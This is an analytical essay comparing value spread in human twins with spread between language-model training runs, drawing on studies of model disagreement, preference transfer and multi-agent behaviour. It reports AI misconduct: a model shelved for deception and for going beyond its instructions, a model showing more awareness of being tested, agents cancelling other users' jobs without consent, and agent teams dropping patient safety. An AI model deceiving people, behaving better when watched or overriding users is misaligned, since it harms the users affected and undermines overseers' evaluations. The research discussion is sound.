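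We can learn little about morals from choices of trees and sentences, but there is similar evidence on Schwartz's ten values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared leading models with several types of human value profile. Most models were closest to the same type, which is at a socially approved extreme rather than near the average person. Agreement between models therefore doesn't mean they agree with most people.

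### Disagreement when principles conflict

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for disagreement instead. A model specification is a developer's document describing how its models should behave. The researchers drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. One request was about charging different prices in rich and poor regions.

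Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. Disagreement was measured by the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever value divided the models more. If six models scored 5 and six scored 2, the standard deviation would be 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

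The models differed partly by developer. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. But models from the same company also disagreed with each other. OpenAI trains its models to follow a single published specification, yet when five of them disagreed strongly about a request, all five failed to meet the specification in 5.1 per cent of cases, compared with 1.1 per cent for randomly chosen requests. Zhang and colleagues traced many of the failures to contradictions in the document. Models are supposed to assume that users have good intentions, for example, but also to withhold dangerous information, and it can be impossible to do both when the user may be a researcher.

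Three AI models that judged whether answers complied with the specification also interpreted it differently, agreeing with one another only about 70 per cent of the time. Random sampling of answers may account for some of the disagreement between the twelve models.

The same models can agree closely on values in general and still disagree in thousands of such cases. Suppose two models both care about honesty and kindness. One gives honesty a weight of 0.60 and kindness 0.40, and the other does the reverse. A user asks for an opinion on a bad poem. If a blunt reply would gain h in honesty and lose k in kindness, a model with weight w on honesty will be blunt when:

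w × h > (1 − w) × k

The first model is blunt when h is more than 0.67 times k, and the second when h is more than 1.5 times k, so they reply differently only when h/k is between 0.67 and 1.5. Most everyday requests fall outside that range because an honest answer, for example about train times, hurts nobody. On the similarity measure that Mazeika and colleagues used, where 1 means identical priorities, the two models would score 0.92. But a test designed to find close conflicts will find many cases where they reply differently.

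The two studies don't contradict each other, because Mazeika and colleagues asked about a broad range of outcomes, many of which differed greatly in appeal, while Zhang and colleagues searched for hard choices. The 70,000 cases are therefore not an estimate of how often models disagree in ordinary use.

Later studies confirm that conflicts bring out differences. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with their choices in concrete conflicts, and found that the models' priorities shifted broadly from one to the other. Even when two models agree on a questionnaire, their answers may therefore be a poor guide to what either does when it has to choose between values.

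Models can also differ in whether they choose between conflicting values at all. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave six models 100 requests involving such conflicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied fully with all 100, GPT-5 with 93, and Claude Opus 4.7 with 35. Opus asked a clarifying question in 60 of the other 65 cases. It may have had much the same priorities as the other models but been less willing to act on them without knowing more.

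### Shared text, copied answers and similar guidelines

Overlapping pretraining text is the most obvious reason for models to be alike, but not the only one. The experiments with OLMo and T5 found that models with the same pretraining had more similar biases. *The One-Word Census* found that the most conformist models were heavily post-trained assistants from the major developers, while the least conformist included models with only light post-training. If pretraining text alone were responsible, the lightly post-trained models should have been just as similar. Size also matters. The smallest models that Nakayashiki and Watanabe tested agreed with each other no more than human readers did, although they presumably learned from much the same kind of text as larger ones.

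Developers often train a model on another model's answers, which can spread values between companies by passing on preferences that nobody intended to copy. Liu and colleagues tested this with pairs of Llama models that held opposite opinions. Each model answered 5,000 questions on common sense, general knowledge or arithmetic, and the researchers trained smaller models on those answers alone. The smaller models moved slightly towards the opinions of the model they learned from, even though the training data contained no opinion questions. The two models in a Llama pair differed by an average of 63 percentage points in agreement score, while the smaller models trained on their answers differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the smaller model. The effect also occurred in Qwen and OLMo models, which come from other developers.

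Removing the obviously bad examples may not prevent this. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports that deleting examples of an unwanted trait from the SFT data often did surprisingly little to remove the trait from the model. One possible explanation is that the remaining, ordinary-looking answers also carried the trait, as the arithmetic answers did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

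Models given similar guidelines should agree where the guidelines are clear but may disagree where they are vague. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, as the specification requires. The specification gives less guidance on what to offer instead, and some models suggested other ways to stay safe while others just refused.

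But models can also agree in ways that their guidelines don't explain. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Under OpenAI's specification, they should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion and, in a similar case, help a tobacco company without moralising. Zhang and colleagues think the models were following the specification's other principle, factual accuracy. The models may instead have learned the same reluctance from shared training text or feedback, and it isn't possible to tell which from their answers alone.

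## Where the comparison between people and trained models holds and where it fails

Researchers have measured how much separately formed agents differ in studies of twins, adoptees, fish, whole countries and language models. They held different things constant in each case and used different measures, so anyone reasoning from one case to another needs to compare the results side by side first.

| Case | What was shared | What varied | Measure | Difference that remained |
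|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twins, politics | Genes, home | Separate experiences, chance | Attitude questionnaires | 65% of the average gap between strangers |
| Identical twins, authoritarianism | Genes, home | Separate experiences, chance | Own and friends' ratings, error removed | 35% of the gap between strangers |
| Identical twins aged 7 to 11, Schwartz's values | Genes, home | Separate experiences, chance | Ratings of short portraits, error removed | 56% to 88% of the gap between strangers |
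| Fraternal twins, politics | Home, half the varying genes | Other genes, separate experiences, chance | Attitude questionnaires | 79% of the gap between strangers |
| Unrelated children in one home, politics | Home | Genes, separate experiences, chance | Estimate from twin data | 91% of the gap between strangers |
| Compatriots, views on sexuality | Country | Genes, homes, experiences | World Values Survey | 83% of the gap between people from anywhere |
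| Clonal fish | Genes, near-identical tanks | Mothers, chance | Distance swum | Lasting differences made up about 30% of the variation |
| Pythia models of one size | Text, architecture | Seed | Multiple-choice science questions | Agreement of about 0.5 (0 is chance, 1 is complete) |
| 12 open models trained on insecure code | Starting model, examples | Seed | Sentence completions | 2 models misaligned with both seeds, 3 with one, 7 with neither |
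| Llama models trained on political answers | Starting model, mix of answers | Training method | Survey questions | Models leaned 0 to 18 points further than their data |
| Twelve models from four companies | Probably much of their text | Most other things | Requests that put two values in conflict | At least two models disagreed on over 220,000 of some 300,000 requests |

Most of the human figures are relative to the average gap between two strangers from one population. Language models don't have an equivalent population. A researcher could treat models from different companies as the strangers, but those models learn from overlapping text and sometimes from one another's answers. They would be unusually similar, which would make the gap between two runs of one procedure look large by comparison.

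Correlations are also hard to compare. Chang and colleagues found that the refusal patterns of small models with the same pretraining data but different pretraining runs correlated at 0.811, while identical twins' political attitudes correlate at 0.58. These figures don't show that the models are more alike than twins, because twin researchers correlate one score across many pairs of people, whereas Chang and colleagues correlated two models' responses across many questions. Their figure therefore includes whatever all models have in common, such as refusing the most obviously dangerous requests.

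The same calculation would raise the twins' figure too. If half the variation in people's ratings of different values follows a pattern common to everyone, and identical twins correlate at 0.58 on the other half, their overall correlation would be 0.50 + (0.50 × 0.58) = 0.79, about the same as the models'.

### Why identical twins are the fairer comparison

Two runs of the same training procedure share an architecture and a reward function, the proposed counterparts of genes. The runs are therefore better compared to identical twins than to ordinary siblings.

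Anyone who reasons from the familiar differences between siblings will expect too much variation between training runs, because some of those differences are genetic. In the pooled political data, fraternal twins share 0.38 of the variance and differ on the other 0.62. Genes account for 0.20 of that 0.62, or about a third. If measurement error is removed, using the conservatism scale's reliability of 0.81, genes account for nearly half of the remaining difference.

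Identical twins are an imperfect comparison for two training runs of the same model. Twins have different friends and teachers, and may read different books. Two training runs use the same documents, usually in a different order, so they share more of their experience than twins do. But a new seed gives a model entirely new starting weights, while twins' brains develop from nearly the same genome. Pope and Turner think that most of the brain's circuits also start out random in their details, which would make this difference smaller, but nobody has measured it.

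The twin studies are a reason to expect some spread in values between training runs, but we can't use them to estimate how much. The Pythia experiments confirm that models trained on identical text can give different answers, at least when the models are small.

Ordinary siblings are closer to models from different developers. Siblings have different genes but grow up in much the same home, and rival companies' models have different designs and rewards but train on overlapping text. The comparison is imperfect because siblings also have the same parents, whereas each company writes its own guidelines.

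Companies can also copy a rival's successful methods or train on its models' answers, which may be one reason why models from different companies seem to be growing more alike. Siblings influence each other too, but they can't adopt each other's genes.

### Feedback and the choice of surroundings

Upbringing corresponds to training data and feedback, but developers have much stronger tools than parents. Parents see only part of what a child does and comment on only some of it. Byrnes similarly argued that parents have little control over what a child finds rewarding.

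In Liu and colleagues' experiment with political opinions, one pass through the reinforcement learning stage produced 20,000 grades: 100 questions, each asked in 25 wordings, with eight graded answers per wording. A parent who commented on a child's political opinions five times a day would need 11 years to make as many comments.

The small effect of the shared home in twin studies doesn't show how much training can change a model. OpenAI's researchers easily made GPT-4o broadly misaligned and then easily reversed the change, and the twin and adoption studies found nothing comparable in people. For this reason, we can't argue that models will rebel just because teenagers do.

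Strong feedback can produce values that are consistent but wrong. If graders prefer confident answers even when they are false, ten training runs may all produce models that give confident false answers, with almost no value spread between them. Behaviour that nobody grades depends more on chance, as with the stereotyped answers that varied with the seed in Han's experiment.

People also choose much of their surroundings, especially as adults, and spending time with like-minded people helps preserve their early differences. In pretraining, by contrast, the developer chooses the text, so a model that has begun to favour one side of an argument still gets the same documents as a model that favours the other.

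Reinforcement learning brings the loop back, because the model trains on its own actions. Suppose a developer rewards models for admitting mistakes, and one run starts this stage with a 1 per cent chance of admitting a mistake while another starts with a 10 per cent chance. If the method compares eight attempts at a time, about 8 per cent of the first run's groups will contain at least one admission, compared with about 57 per cent of the second's. The second run therefore gets about seven times as many chances to learn from the reward. It may quickly become honest while the first run settles into hiding its mistakes, even though both have the same reward function.

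Agents that keep learning after release, like Byrnes's cloned adults in their different jobs, would have a similar loop if they had some influence over which tasks they take on.

### One model, many copies

A child grows up to be one person, but a company can run one set of weights as a million assistants at once.

Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance, independent of everyone else's, of growing up willing to betray a friend for money. Among a million people, about 10,000 will have this flaw. The standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100, so the number will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300. The other 990,000 can organise to deal with a minority of that size.

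Suppose that a training run has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model with the same flaw, and that a company makes a million copies of the result. Either all of the copies have the flaw or none do. The average over many such companies is still 10,000 flawed copies, but the standard deviation of the number of flawed copies is about 99,500, a thousand times larger than for people.

Using more models changes the risk but doesn't remove it. If ten companies each trained their own model and made 100,000 copies, the chance that at least one batch was flawed would rise from 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. But it would be almost impossible for all million copies to be flawed if the flaws arose independently, which is doubtful when models are trained on overlapping text and on answers copied from other models.

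Human flaws aren't fully independent either. For people, the standard deviation is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

where N is the number of people, p is each person's chance of having the flaw, and ρ is the correlation between any two people. With a ρ of only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 100 to about 10,000. Common laws, schools and media can create correlations like that, and whole countries do shift, as Pakistan did on obedience in children. A million people are still much less uniform than a million copies.

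All this applies to a flaw that a model either has or lacks. If every copy instead lies in 1 per cent of conversations, about 10,000 out of a million separate conversations will contain a lie, give or take 100, much as with people. Copies differ from people again when many of them face the same situation at once, because they may all make the same choice.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied agents that sent jobs to two simulated servers. In one test, nine agents each had an unfinished job and one last chance to submit it. The larger server could process six jobs and the smaller one two. The larger server had been out of order, but every agent had a record showing that it was working again. In all 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that also knew such a recovery would last, all nine agents chose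 the larger server, so three jobs in each group failed while the smaller server went unused. Any one agent that chose the smaller server instead would have been certain to succeed, rather than having a six-in-nine chance.

Each agent in a group was then given a different number, with no instruction about what to do with it. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this spread the agents across the servers and they completed more jobs, although the overall popularity of each server barely changed. The task tests coordination and has little to do with morals, but the result suggests that some variety among agents is useful, and that people already have some of it because they bring different habits and temperaments to a decision.

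### The same weights in different situations

Copies of one model can also behave very differently in different roles. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents that all used the same model. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000, so no program could do both, and the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

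Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent with the same weights. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A second task was to recommend news articles from a collection in which the most popular ones were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points on this task, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer who had measured the gap on one task could not have predicted it on the other.

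Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole program or fix a problem they found. Across the five models, all from Anthropic, a single agent's advantage over a team averaged 24 points, but it fell to 4 points when the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements brought teams to about the level of single agents. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in the news task.

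None of these gaps is value spread, because the weights were the same. But a researcher who tested one training run alone and another in a team could easily mistake the effect of the situation for a difference in values. The same mistake is possible with people. Srinivasan and colleagues cite John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiments on bystanders who fail to help when others are present. If one twin ignores an accident when she is in a crowd, and her sister stops to help on an empty road, they may still care equally.

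The team members had a common goal, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent its own user. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers needed more computing than their shared budget allowed, and their agents had to decide which jobs to run. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents, one per researcher, achieved 30 per cent even though they could message each other. Many did nothing in large groups. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen.

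Identical values don't guarantee that agents will work well together. Identical twins who are both lawyers could have the same idea of justice and still oppose each other at trial because they represent different clients.

In the same setting, behavior also differed between developers. On average, agents that used GPT or Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per trial, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Trials with such interference usually had better overall results, so the models may differ in how readily they override someone to improve the overall result.

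### Choosing between runs

A developer can train a model ten times, test every run and release the best, but parents can't choose among copies of a child. Value spread is useful for this selection because identical runs would leave the developer nothing to choose between.

If test scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average. That is its advantage on the test. Its expected advantage in the value that the developer cares about is smaller:

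expected gain = r × 1.54 standard deviations

Here r is the correlation across runs between the test score and the true value. Half of the apparent gain is real if r is 0.50, and none of it is real if r is zero.

| Number of runs | Gain on the test | True gain if r = 0.80 | True gain if r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 0.75 |

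With these figures, choosing between two runs with the better test helps almost as much as choosing among ten with the worse one. Ten full pretraining runs would also cost ten times as much as one, so a developer would more plausibly repeat only the later, cheaper stages, where the runs may vary less.

The gains also depend on the size of the standard deviation. On the stereotype test with ten Pythia runs, the standard deviation was 0.84 percentage points, so the best of ten runs would typically beat the average by about 1.3 points. Yahia and colleagues found that the best run on one stereotype test was not the best on another, which suggests r can be low even between tests with similar aims.

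A developer can reject a finished model if its behavior falls below some standard. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was also more prone to deception than OpenAI's earlier models. GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of ten identical attempts, so its failure doesn't show how much chance matters in training.

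How much such a standard achieves depends on how accurate the test is. Suppose that 10 per cent of models have a dangerous flaw, and that a test rejects 80 per cent of the flawed models and 5 per cent of the sound ones. Of 100 models, 2 flawed and 85.5 sound ones would pass on average, so 2.3 per cent of the models that passed would be flawed. If the test rejected only 20 per cent of the flawed models, the figure would be 8.6 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected with no test. If the company made a million copies of a flawed model that had passed, every copy would have the flaw.

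A test may catch fewer flaws if models recognise it and behave better than they otherwise would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews OpenAI's own findings about GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. The model scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is falling behind on alignment, though the scores alone can't show whether he is right.

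Developers can also repair a model and test it again. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, describes an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio tested an early version with the separate filters for biological content switched off, and the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The whole exchange took less than three weeks.

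Repairs of this kind can make a test less informative. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the model may learn to handle that test's questions without changing much elsewhere. Testing the model on questions that weren't used in the repair would show whether this happened.

### Whether questionnaires measure the same thing in models

Psychologists have spent decades checking that values questionnaires work for people. Those checks don't automatically apply to language models, even when a model's answers look sensible.

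A questionnaire can fail to measure values in models the same way it does in people, and this can happen in two ways. The questions may group differently, so that answers about obedience correlate with answers about tradition in people but not in models. Or the groups may be the same, but individual questions may reflect the underlying value more strongly in one population than in the other. For example, agreement that obedience is a virtue might rise by half a point for each step in authoritarianism among people, but by a full point among models. A one-point gap between two models would then represent half as large a difference in authoritarianism as the same gap between two people. A questionnaire has metric invariance if a given change in the trait shifts the answers to each question by the same amount in both populations.

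Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested a personality questionnaire for metric invariance between people and language models, which means that each question is tied to its trait equally strongly in both. They gave the models information about particular people, such as their answers to earlier surveys, and had the models answer as those people would. The models' answers often fell into roughly the expected groups. But none of the comparisons showed metric invariance, and more than half of the questions were tied to their traits more strongly or more weakly in the models than in people.

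The models also matched people's averages better than they matched individuals. On a set of 17 decision tasks, their average accuracy was 68 to 72 per cent, but the correlations between the models' and people's answers to single questions were mostly below 0.30. The models' answers generally varied less than people's and leaned towards the textbook answer. In a scenario about whether to accept a vaccine, five of the models refused it in 0.2 to 9.4 per cent of cases, compared with about 45 per cent for people. If models' answers about values cluster in the same way, a questionnaire could make two training runs look more alike than their behaviour would.

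These results show that plausible average scores are weak evidence that a questionnaire works. But the models were imitating people, and a poor imitation doesn't prove that a questionnaire is useless for measuring a model's own values.

Schwartz's circle describes how people's values differ from one another, so testing whether it applies to models would require many separately trained models, to see whether they differ in the same pattern. Giving one model the questionnaire a thousand times shows only how that model's answers fluctuate. The fifty Pythia runs would be enough to start with, but models that small probably can't answer the questionnaire sensibly.

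Models are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can ask a model the same question many times without it remembering its earlier answers. If a single answer has a reliability of 0.30, the average of 20 answers has a reliability of (20 × 0.30) / (1 + 19 × 0.30), or about 0.90. Averaging reduces random fluctuation but not fixed habits. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a model that had learned to favour high option numbers would have kept favouring them however often the researchers asked.

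Kandler and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in people by also asking the twins' friends. For models, the nearest equivalent is a record of what they do when their actions affect someone else, such as how often an agent cancels other users' jobs without asking. A habit of choosing high option numbers can't produce that record. A model that recognises a test could still behave better than usual, so records from ordinary use would be more informative than those from experiments.
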